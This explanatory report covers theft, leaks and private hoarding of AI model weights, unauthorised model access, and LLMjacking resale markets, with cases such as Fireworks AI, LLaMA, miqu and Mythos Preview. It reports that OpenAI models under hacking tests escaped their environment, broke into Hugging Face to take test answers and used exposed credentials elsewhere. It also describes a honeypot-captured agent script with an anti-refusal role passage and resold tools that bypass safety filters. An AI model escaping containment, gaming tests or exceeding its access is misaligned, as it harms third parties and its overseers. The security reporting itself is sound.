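# Theft, Leaks and Private Stockpiling of AI Models: Cases, Safeguards and Oversight

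## What can be taken from an AI developer, and who might take it?

AI model theft is a computer crime in which someone copies, uses or takes control of a trained AI system without the owner's permission. Those who do it include hobbyists, criminals, a company's own staff and foreign intelligence services. A related practice is private stockpiling, in which one person or a small group keeps many models, lawfully or otherwise. Most of the vocabulary in this subject comes from how companies build and run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

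### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by other numbers through many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are its **weights**, also called parameters. A training procedure sets them automatically by going through a very large amount of text and adjusting them a little at a time to improve the predictions. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

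Developers save the weights to disk at intervals during training and again afterwards. Each saved copy is called a **checkpoint**, and engineers also use the word for a compressed version that is cheaper to run. A developer may therefore hold many copies of one model in different places. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways an attacker can get round a company's main defences.

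Training an AI model is expensive. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years of **compute** (the processing power that AI chips supply), along with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. **Inference**, or running the finished model to get answers, is much cheaper. RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three English words make about four tokens). The French developer Mistral (2026) now charges $2.10 per million tokens of output from its largest model, or about a fifth of a cent per thousand.

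The main reason to steal weights is to avoid having to gather the chips, data and engineering skill needed to rebuild a model from scratch. Someone who has the weights needs only compute for inference and the architecture, meaning the plan of the model's layers. RAND notes that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Running the largest models still requires data-centre chips or a very well-equipped workstation, but it takes a small fraction of the compute used in training.

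A **closed model** is one whose weights stay with the developer. Users send questions to the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor use and ban accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes the weights for anyone to download, and cannot monitor or cut off use of the downloaded copies. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such a model is a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Open-weight is a narrower term than open source, which refers to publishing the program's source code.

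### The size of a model

According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mistral released Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 through Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. The model's dimensions are public, so it is a convenient yardstick for closed models, whose sizes outsiders mostly have to estimate.

Mistral gives the total as 1.05 trillion parameters. The space each one takes depends on how precisely the file records it. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the model takes 1.05 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits, it takes half that, 525 gigabytes (GB). A 2 TB consumer drive can hold either version.

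A fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes each second. At that rate, the 1.05 TB 8-bit version would take about 2.3 hours to transfer, and the 4-bit version would take 70 minutes. On a connection a tenth as fast, the 8-bit version would take about 23 hours.

The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning each token passes through only a small part of the network, here about 52 billion parameters. This reduces computation but not the size of the file. As Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) points out, different tasks use different experts, so the whole model must be available.

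Actual files are larger than the simple sum. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is about 610 GB, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. This is probably because only the expert weights were compressed and the 4-bit format needs extra scaling factors to keep errors small, as NVIDIA reports for the earlier Mistral Large 3. Hobbyists and toolmakers have compressed the file much further. The other sizes below come from Spider's Web and from Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own machine.

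| Nominal bits per parameter | Size by arithmetic | Published file | Time for the published file at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.05 TB | 1.1 TB | 2.4 hours |
| 4 | 525 GB | 610 GB | 1.4 hours |
| 2 | 263 GB | 298 to 378 GB | 40 to 50 minutes |
| 1 | 131 GB | about 233 GB | 31 minutes |

Compression reduces quality somewhat. Unsloth claims that its 1-bit version keeps 91% of the accuracy of the model's first-choice predictions, but the company is promoting its own files.

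RAND counts a model's size as a help to the defender, since a company can notice or block a transfer of terabytes more easily than a small one. But a fast line can carry that much data in a couple of hours, so size helps only if someone is watching the line or has limited what can leave by it. Trade secrets about how to train a model lack even that protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a RAND workshop observed that some of the most valuable ideas in the field could leak in a conversation at a party.

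### A copy, the use of a model, and command over it

People use "stealing an AI" to mean three different acts. An intruder can copy the weights, use the model while the weights stay where they are, or take control of the running system. The acts differ most in what the owner can still do afterwards. Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other firms, involved something close to each of the three, though the public accounts are brief and second-hand.

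One thing that can be taken is a copy of the model. Fireworks AI has been breached twice. In the earlier breach, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts and in some cases reached partly built models, as UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports from Bloomberg. The later breach exposed data that included model weights, according to Inc. Russia, which relays a statement by Fireworks. Most of the models Fireworks serves are already public, so the more damaging loss would be of versions that customers had trained further for their own purposes. Those customers would have lost their weights through a supplier's systems, however good their own security was.

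When someone copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has the original and may not notice the copying. Changing the company's passwords does not affect the copy, which runs on the thief's hardware with no connection to the developer. The developer cannot see what anyone asks the copied model, refuse a request or withdraw the file. A court can order the thief to delete the copy, but nobody can be certain that no other copy exists. If the thief posts the weights publicly, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies, as RAND observes of any publicly available model.

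Unauthorised use leaves the weights with the owner. The intruder gets in with a stolen password, with an access key of the kind that programs use to reach a paid service, or through a server that someone left open to the internet. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that Fireworks believes its attackers wanted money and may have intended to sell tokens obtained through unauthorised access to language models. The owner can stop the use by cancelling the key or closing the server, but it cannot undo the bill or take back the answers already given and any private data that went with them. Notion, a maker of note-taking software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks on 3 November, by which time the attackers had the chat transcripts of about 1% of Notion's users.

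Someone who can use a model can also copy part of its ability through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training a second model on them. RAND includes this "mimicry" in its study of weight theft, although no weight files are taken. Cutting off access prevents further collection but does not affect a model already trained.

Command means changing or directing the system as it runs. Without taking anything away, a person with command might rewrite the standing instructions that shape every answer, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, swap in altered weights, or give orders to the AI agents that work inside a company. RAND treats protecting a model's integrity as a separate problem and leaves it out of its study of weights. The Fireworks affair offers a parallel from ordinary software, in which an extension that users had reason to trust served someone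 else's purpose. Inc. Russia reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, said an attacker obtained an access key Cursor had given to Fireworks, then used credentials found in the exposed material to publish the malicious extension.

After an intrusion of this sort, the owner still has the weights. It can reload a clean checkpoint, lock the intruder out and check what the system did in the meantime. Cursor said it found and blocked the attacker's last activity on 1 November. But recovery depends on somebody noticing the intrusion, and on the intruder not controlling access to the system, as a senior engineer or executive might.

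The sooner a security team ends unauthorised use or command, the less damage results. But when someone takes a copy, most of the damage is fixed once the transfer finishes, and discovering the theft a week rather than a year later mainly changes what the owner can prove.

### The private actors

The least equipped are **curious hobbyists**. They want to see how a restricted model behaves, own something few others have, or win standing among fellow enthusiasts. Some believe that all weights should be public and would release what they found. The lowest level on RAND's scale of attackers is one person with some training, several days and up to $1,000. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even this person could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and staff who fall for a deception. Their ratings concerned secrets about training methods, which are easier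 to steal than a terabyte of weights. But these attacks succeed because of the defender's mistakes and require little skill, and that explanation applies more widely.

**Criminals seeking money** have more time and better tools, and the larger groups have about ten professionals and a budget of up to $1 million for one operation. Their simplest business is selling access, because a stolen key sells immediately and the victim pays for the compute. Stolen weights are harder to profit from. A gang that offered a stolen model as a public service would need a great many chips and have to compete with the owner's prices, and the owner might recognise the model from its answers. Extortion or a quiet sale to one buyer looks more plausible.

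**Employees and contractors** may have little money or technical skill, but they have lawful access. Their motive may be a grievance, a job offer from a rival, plans for their own company, a political conviction or a wish to keep working on something at home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insider who may see certain material acts "without authorization" by passing it to someone who may not, because the term refers to the transfer and not to the insider's own access. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about as much. The 32 security and AI specialists interviewed for the 2024 study generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The group also includes former staff, suppliers and, as the Fireworks customers learned, a supplier's own cloud provider.

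**Wealthy individuals and small firms** have no category of their own in RAND's scheme, which sorts attackers by resources, though it does mention industrial espionage. They deserve separate attention because a rich person or a firm with a few racks of chips could run a stolen frontier model, while a hobbyist may lack the hardware. They could use it to build a product, catch up with a competitor, or have a capable system that no outside company monitors. They also don't have to steal the model themselves, since they can buy it from someone who has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about stolen training methods, which a thief without resources could sell to someone better placed to use them. A buyer of stolen weights is in an even stronger position, because the weights work without further research.

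States can mount larger operations than other attackers. For its highest priorities, one of the most capable states can commit the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion to a single operation. States also have means that no private person has, including legal cover, the ability to intercept communications networks and the power to pressure companies within their borders.

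### Two meanings of hoarding

A person who "hoards" models may be acting lawfully. Anyone may download Mistral Large 4, and its licence permits further training and commercial use, although offering the model to others as a service requires a separate agreement with Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A 20 TB hard disk would hold 32 models of that size in 4-bit versions. There are good reasons to keep such a collection. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

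A lawful collection may also contain models that refuse nothing. "Abliteration" strips out a model's tendency to decline requests, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under that term on Hugging Face. These models were not stolen, so any concern about a large private stock of them is about what the owner can do with it and whether publishing the weights was wise. The industry is split on whether publication is wise. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that they help defenders, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

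A stockpile of stolen weights raises other questions, which apply even to a single file: how it left the owner's control, whether keeping it or passing it on is an offence, and whether the developer had a duty to protect it and report the theft.

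## Which model weights have leaked or been stolen?

Few models are known to have leaked or been stolen. Three leaked onto the open internet between 2022 and 2024: an image model from NovelAI, Meta's LLaMA, and an early Mistral model nicknamed "miqu". In October 2026, intruders gained access to models that customers had stored with Fireworks AI. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

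### Three leaks, 2022 to 2024

NovelAI, a service run by the American company Anlatan, sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. Its first image generator, launched at the start of October 2022, was a version of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion that Anlatan had trained further on anime art. Anlatan did not release the new weights. On 6 October an intruder broke into the company's accounts on GitHub and other code repositories. A link to the stolen files, about 50 GB including program code and weights, soon appeared on the message board 4chan. The model could run on a gaming graphics card, and hobbyists quickly adopted it. They also averaged its weights with those of other image models, and these blends kept circulating under new names. Anlatan acknowledged the breach and kept its service running, but it could not stop the files from spreading.

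Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence, so many people outside the company soon held copies. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan. As far as anyone knows, one recipient passed the files on, without any break-in. The four models total about 117 billion parameters, or roughly 235 GB at 16 bits each. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies and continued to supply approved researchers. In July 2023, it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

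The third model appeared on Hugging Face in late January 2024, when an anonymous account uploaded "miqu-1-70b" in several compressed versions. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's paid models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. Enthusiasts converted the files back to a higher-precision format to adapt the model and blend it with others. Mistral didn't demand that the files be removed, but Mensch suggested in a comment on the download page that the uploader might credit the company.

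Only NovelAI lost its weights to a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given copies to outsiders, whose staff and computers they could not supervise. NovelAI also had the most to lose, because the leaked model was the product it had just started selling. Mistral had already moved on from miqu, and Meta later gave away a better model than the one that leaked.

### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

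Fireworks AI's customers had the next documented losses. The company tells them that training a model on its systems can leave datasets, checkpoints and finished models stored there. According to its *Data security*, Fireworks AI encrypts what it stores, including models, datasets and LoRA adapters.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Microsoft researchers introduced the method in 2021 and used it to cut the storage needed for each customised version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. A thief who takes an adapter trained for a public model can legally download the rest. The large size of full model files helps a developer notice a theft, but an adapter is so small that its owner gets little of this protection.

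Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. In its early notice, the company said someone had used internal credentials to read environment variables, the settings where software keeps passwords and access keys, in a limited number of customer accounts. It had found no evidence of access to models, training data or customers' queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Fireworks revised this description on 9 November. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the new version, which reported an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for "a limited set of accounts".

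The company thus confirmed that the intruders reached customers' models, but its wording is vague. An "incomplete model" could be a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which may work well enough to use or train further, or a model with missing files, which might not run at all. "Impact" could mean that the intruders copied the files or only that they had access to them.

The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruders reached the machines through that provider and ran their own program on them, exposing more customer data. Fireworks noticed the activity the same day, according to Inc. Russia. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the intruders took tens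 of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

Press accounts differ on which breach exposed finished weights. Inc. Russia lists weights among the losses from the second breach. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* also draws on the updated bulletin and reports that the intruders compromised "model weights and datasets for certain customers", but does not tie the loss to either date. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the data stolen in the second breach only as datasets, other AI-related data and billing records. Most likely, both breaches exposed some customers' weights. None of these accounts names any of the models or reports how many of Fireworks' more than 10,000 customers lost weights.

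Greig reports that investigators traced the first Fireworks breach to a well-known, financially motivated cybercriminal group that the company did not name. Fireworks gave no information about who carried out the second, according to Claims Journal. No group has publicly claimed either breach, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, which cites TechCrunch.

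Three customers have described their own losses:

- **Uber** learned of the first breach on 9 October and cut its data connections with Fireworks. It notified 149,346 people that the intruders had taken personal data, including driver's licence numbers. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its data at Fireworks, but they did not go off because the intruders were using Fireworks' own credentials.
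- **Notion** heard from Fireworks on the evening of 2 November and at first believed that the breach affected only synthetic test data. Fireworks warned on 6 November that the intruders might have real customer records, and the list of losses became final on 8 November, as UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* recounts. Most of the stolen chat transcripts could not be linked to a particular account, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.
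- **Cursor** reported that the key it had given Fireworks opened a shared storage area. The attacker copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding assistant from it, and some of those records contained further credentials. Up to 5,000 people may have received the malicious extension, which was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

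None of the three is reported to have lost weights. Notion used Fireworks to classify data and run open-weight models, so it may have had no private weights there. Cursor is a more likely candidate because, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* notes, it used Fireworks for training as well as inference. But the published summaries of Cursor's incident report mention session records, code archives, support data and credentials, not models. The customers whose weights the intruders reached have apparently not come forward.

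The intruders may not have been looking for models. Fireworks has said the evidence points to LLMjacking, in which criminals run up charges on other people's AI accounts or resell the access. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, and public reports describe a pattern of attacks on stored keys. Wiz found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame one group for all the incidents, according to Infobae. If the thieves took the models at Fireworks only incidentally, they may have no use for them and no buyer.

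### What a break-in at Hugging Face exposed

Hugging Face holds far more models than Fireworks. Most are public, but companies also use it to store private ones. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack started with a malicious dataset that made one of its processing machines run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

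On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or the demonstration apps it calls Spaces, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. The company revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to the police. At the time of the disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached data belonging to partners or customers.

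Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and took the answers from its production database. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the cloud company Modal Labs was also affected. Modal's chief technology officer said the breach involved no flaw in Modal's systems.

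The finding about tampering matters to anyone who downloads from Hugging Face, because an intruder who altered a popular model could reach a very large number of users. It has little bearing on theft, since nobody needs to steal a public model and an intruder can copy a private one without changing it. Owners of private models need to know which storage the stolen credentials could open and whether anyone used them to read it. The July disclosure doesn't include that detail. OpenAI's account suggests that the models were searching for test answers rather than weights, but a human thief with the same credentials might have looked for private models.

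Two years earlier, security researchers at Wiz had shown that this was possible. They uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, the hosting company Replicate and the AI platform of the German software firm SAP, then got past the barriers between customers. One of the researchers told TechTarget, in *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, that they had reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models and datasets. The hosts fixed the flaws.

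Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found a similar weakness in Google's Vertex AI. One malicious model deployed there could have exposed all the other customised models in the same project, according to Dark Reading's *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs*. Google fixed that flaw too. Researchers demonstrated both flaws, and neither report describes criminals using them before that.

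Hugging Face also had an intrusion in 2024, in which someone may have obtained access keys that customers had stored in Spaces. The company revoked the exposed Hugging Face tokens and told the affected users, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. The article mentions no stolen models. Like the first Fireworks notice, it concerns keys, and what a thief can reach with a stolen key depends on the permissions its owner gave it.

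### Source code is not weights

News reports sometimes describe a leak of an AI company's software as a leak of its AI. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, a tool that programmers run on their own computers to have Claude write and edit software. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that the leak exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 500,000 lines of code over about three hours.

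The leaked Claude Code files don't contain Claude's weights. Claude Code is a program that prepares requests, sends them to the Claude model on remote servers and carries out the actions that come back. The files show how Anthropic built it, which is useful to a competitor and to anyone looking for security flaws in it, but someone who compiled the code would still need a paid account to get an answer from the model. A thief with Claude's weights could run the model, and could write a substitute for Claude Code in much less time than it took to train Claude. The malicious Claude Code extension at Cursor was a separate incident, in which an attacker altered a copy of Anthropic's extension.

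For a short time, OpenAI accidentally let some paying users of its coding tool Codex select GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models from a menu. They could use the models but not copy them, and OpenAI ended the access by correcting the menu.

### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading closed model?

No developer, court or government had publicly confirmed such a theft by late 2026. LLaMA is the closest case, since it came from one of the largest AI companies, but Meta had already distributed it to outsiders. Miqu came from a closed line of models, but Mistral considered it outdated.

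The lack of public reports is weaker evidence against theft than it seems. All three early leaks became known because somebody posted the files publicly. If a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, there are no public files to reveal the theft, and the developer may not notice it.

A developer that notices a breach may not disclose it. In 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the technology behind the company's models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. The company did not contact the FBI either. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, OpenAI stayed quiet because the forum was separate from its other systems and held no customer data. The hacker is not known to have reached any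 weights, but a company could use the same reasoning to keep quiet about a theft of weights, since they aren't customer data.

An early denial may also turn out to be wrong. About a month after discovering its first breach, Fireworks said the intruders had reached incomplete models. Its first notice may have been an honest account of what investigators knew at the time. A company can report "no evidence of access" when investigators have checked every record or when they have only begun to look.

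The absence of any public report is stronger evidence that a model's weights haven't been stolen if most thefts become public. If an observer initially puts the chance of theft at 10% and expects 30% of such thefts to have become public by now, the absence of a report should lower the estimate only to about 7%. If the observer instead expects 90% to have become public, the estimate should fall to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of thefts become public.

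That rate probably varies a lot with the thief. A hobbyist who wanted credit would post the files, and thousands of people would have them within a day. A gang selling access to a stolen model would have to advertise it, which makes discovery likely. The weights of a leading closed model are therefore unlikely to be in wide circulation. The absence of public reports is much weaker evidence against a wealthy buyer or a small firm running one copy on its own machines.

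AI companies' candour about other incidents is only partly reassuring. OpenAI published a detailed account of what its models did to Hugging Face, including its own failures. But Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and announced it five days earlier. When someone copies weights from a developer's own servers, there may be no outside victim to announce it.

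## How do outsiders use a restricted or paid model without permission?

In April 2026, a small group of enthusiasts reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly.

### The Mythos Preview case

Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. An attacker could use the same skill to break into systems. Anthropic therefore announced on 7 April that it would give the model only to about 40 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. It called the programme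 Project Glasswing.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for information about unreleased models. According to Gizmodo, they use bots to search the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of these models.

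The group reportedly got in by combining a member's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor with information from a breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies AI companies with people to write and grade training material. Mercor had confirmed the breach at the end of March, saying it was one of thousands of companies affected when hackers tampered with LiteLLM, free software that routes requests to AI models. The Mercor data included details of Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess the new model's online location. Presumably Anthropic named its model addresses consistently, so someone who knew the old ones could predict the next. The address should have been useless without a login, which the contractor's credentials provided.

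Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. In that statement, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used the model. No later findings appear to be public, so it isn't known how many people used Mythos, when they lost access, or whether Anthropic noticed anything before Bloomberg asked.

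The group says it did nothing harmful. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members tried Mythos on tasks such as building simple websites and did not use it for cyberattacks. Bloomberg relied on documents it viewed and one unnamed person, who seems to have been the member with the contractor's access. Such documents can show that somebody used the model, but they are weaker evidence that nobody in the group used it for harm. If the vendor's environment kept a record of the requests, Anthropic could check the group's claim.

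The same person claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. This is plausible, since a method for guessing one address might work for several, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. No published account suggests that anyone copied the weights of Mythos or any other model. The case is one of unauthorised access, although some headlines called it a leak.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that something like this "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across that many people. If 5,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. But the outsiders reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, not a Glasswing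 partner, and the supplier's staff are in addition to the thousands Lindner had in mind. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* concluded that restricting a model through vendors' environments instead of technical controls is risky for a developer.

### LLMjacking as a business

The Discord group apparently wanted to try a model that few others had, but criminals who practise LLMjacking want money and mostly use models that anyone could pay for. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computers. Researchers first documented LLMjacking attacks in mid-2024, according to the security firm Sysdig.

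A provider answers any request that carries a valid API key, a code that identifies the customer, and charges that customer for each token of text. Thieves find some keys in public code on GitHub, where programmers have left them by mistake. More often, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), they start with a stolen credential for a company's cloud account, which may give access to much more than a model. Some trick people who have already logged in into handing over their login token, which bypasses both the password and the second login step. Others look for model servers that are connected to the internet without a password.

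The people who steal access often don't use it themselves. Google's analysts found that one group breaks into companies while another runs services the analysts call **LLM Mixers**, which pool stolen access from many victims and resell it to subscribers. A subscriber sends a question to the mixer, which passes it to the model using a victim's key and returns the answer. If one victim cancels a key, the mixer can switch to another. One mixer, Jet Night, has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

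The marketplace Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can profit at its price only by using stolen keys. Google linked it to at least one supplier of such keys, though a reseller could also save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one it advertises. Another marketplace, silver.inc, sells access at 40 to 60% below the normal price, according to Techzine.

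Some customers of cheap resellers don't intend to buy stolen access and may not know whose account is being charged. Unit 42 describes a large grey market of short-lived vendors, known as "transfer stations", which has grown because the leading models are expensive and their developers don't sell them everywhere. One advertisement in Chinese offered Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, or less than $5.

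Resellers also see everything that passes through their service, including any company code or private letters a customer pastes in. Because they already deal in stolen access, customers have little reason to trust them with this material.

### What Google and Mandiant found

The largest published losses appear in *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, released on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had investigated several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totalled $1 million at some organisations before the intruders lost access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

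A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Help Net Security connects those calls with a bill of nearly $1 million, which would be about $2 per call. That is expensive for a single question but possible for a coding agent that sends long files with every request. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports the calls and the bill separately, so the charges may have built up over a longer period.

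The victim loses far more than the thief earns. A $1 million bill equals the price of more than 16,000 months of a Jet Night subscription, and nothing suggests that Jet Night earned that much from one victim's key. Jet Night has no financial reason to limit subscribers' use, since heavy use costs it nothing.

In several incidents, the victim had not been using AI services and had left them switched off in its cloud account, and the intruders turned them on. Such a company has little reason to set a spending limit on AI or watch for unusual use, and Unit 42 notes that it may learn of the theft only when the monthly bill arrives. Sugue reports that one intruder checked the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

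A stolen key can also lead to a wider break-in. Intruders searched company databases for administrator passwords and created extra accounts so they could get back in, disguising one as a tool for reducing bills. In another case, the attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM, the routing software also involved in the Mercor breach, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Cancelling the original key would not have been enough to shut out the attackers in any of these cases.

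Later in November, Google described a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that used leaked credentials to make millions of calls in about 24 hours before the victim's access was cut off. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports both this case and the earlier figures.

These findings come from real investigations at several cloud and AI providers, so they are good evidence that such losses happen, though poor evidence of how often. Companies usually call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so its cases are probably worse than most. The published figures are maximums, with no averages given. They are also charges, not necessarily payments, because a provider can forgive a fraudulent bill. Google also sells cloud security, so it benefits when customers worry about it.

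### What decoy servers recorded

Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, researchers at Symantec, another security company, set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and recorded the requests it received. In their study, published in October 2026, they counted more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs checking which models were available, trying stolen keys or looking for configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

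One visitor sent the decoy a complete set of working instructions for an AI agent, telling it to look for new victims, break into their websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software to mine cryptocurrency. The agent was to carry on for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. A long passage designed to stop the model refusing included an instruction to play a companion devoted to the operator. A day later, a request from a different address tried to get the decoy to decode a script that would install mining software.

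In this case the model's owner would have paid for the planning of attacks on other people, and the operators would have stayed anonymous and avoided a ban. A developer that detects dangerous requests can suspend the account behind them, but if the key was stolen, that account belongs to the victim. Identity checks on cloud customers have the same weakness, because the person using the stolen key is not the customer the provider verified.

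The figure of 127,000 counts requests, not hijackings, and a single scanner can send thousands of them. The number of addresses doesn't equal the number of attackers either, since criminals change addresses and legitimate researchers also scan the internet. The published summary omits the length of the monitoring period, so the total can't be converted into a daily rate. Most importantly, a decoy doesn't carry out the instructions it receives. The study shows that people look for unprotected models and that at least one of them had an elaborate plan for using what they found, but it can't show how many real servers they hijacked or whether the agent would have worked.

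An earlier honeypot study makes it more likely that the interest is real. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on decoys run by their company, Pillar Security. They traced a campaign from the search for exposed servers to the sale of access through silver.inc. The two studies' totals can't show whether attacks increased during the year, because the studies used different decoys and one counted sessions while the other counted requests.

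### Storm-2139

Most of the people behind these services are known only by nicknames. Microsoft identified some of them in a case that began in 2024. Its investigators found that a group, which Microsoft called Storm-2139, was using stolen customer keys to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had collected customers' credentials from public sources, built software to bypass the safety filters, and sold access with instructions for producing forbidden material. The material included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft divided the participants into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

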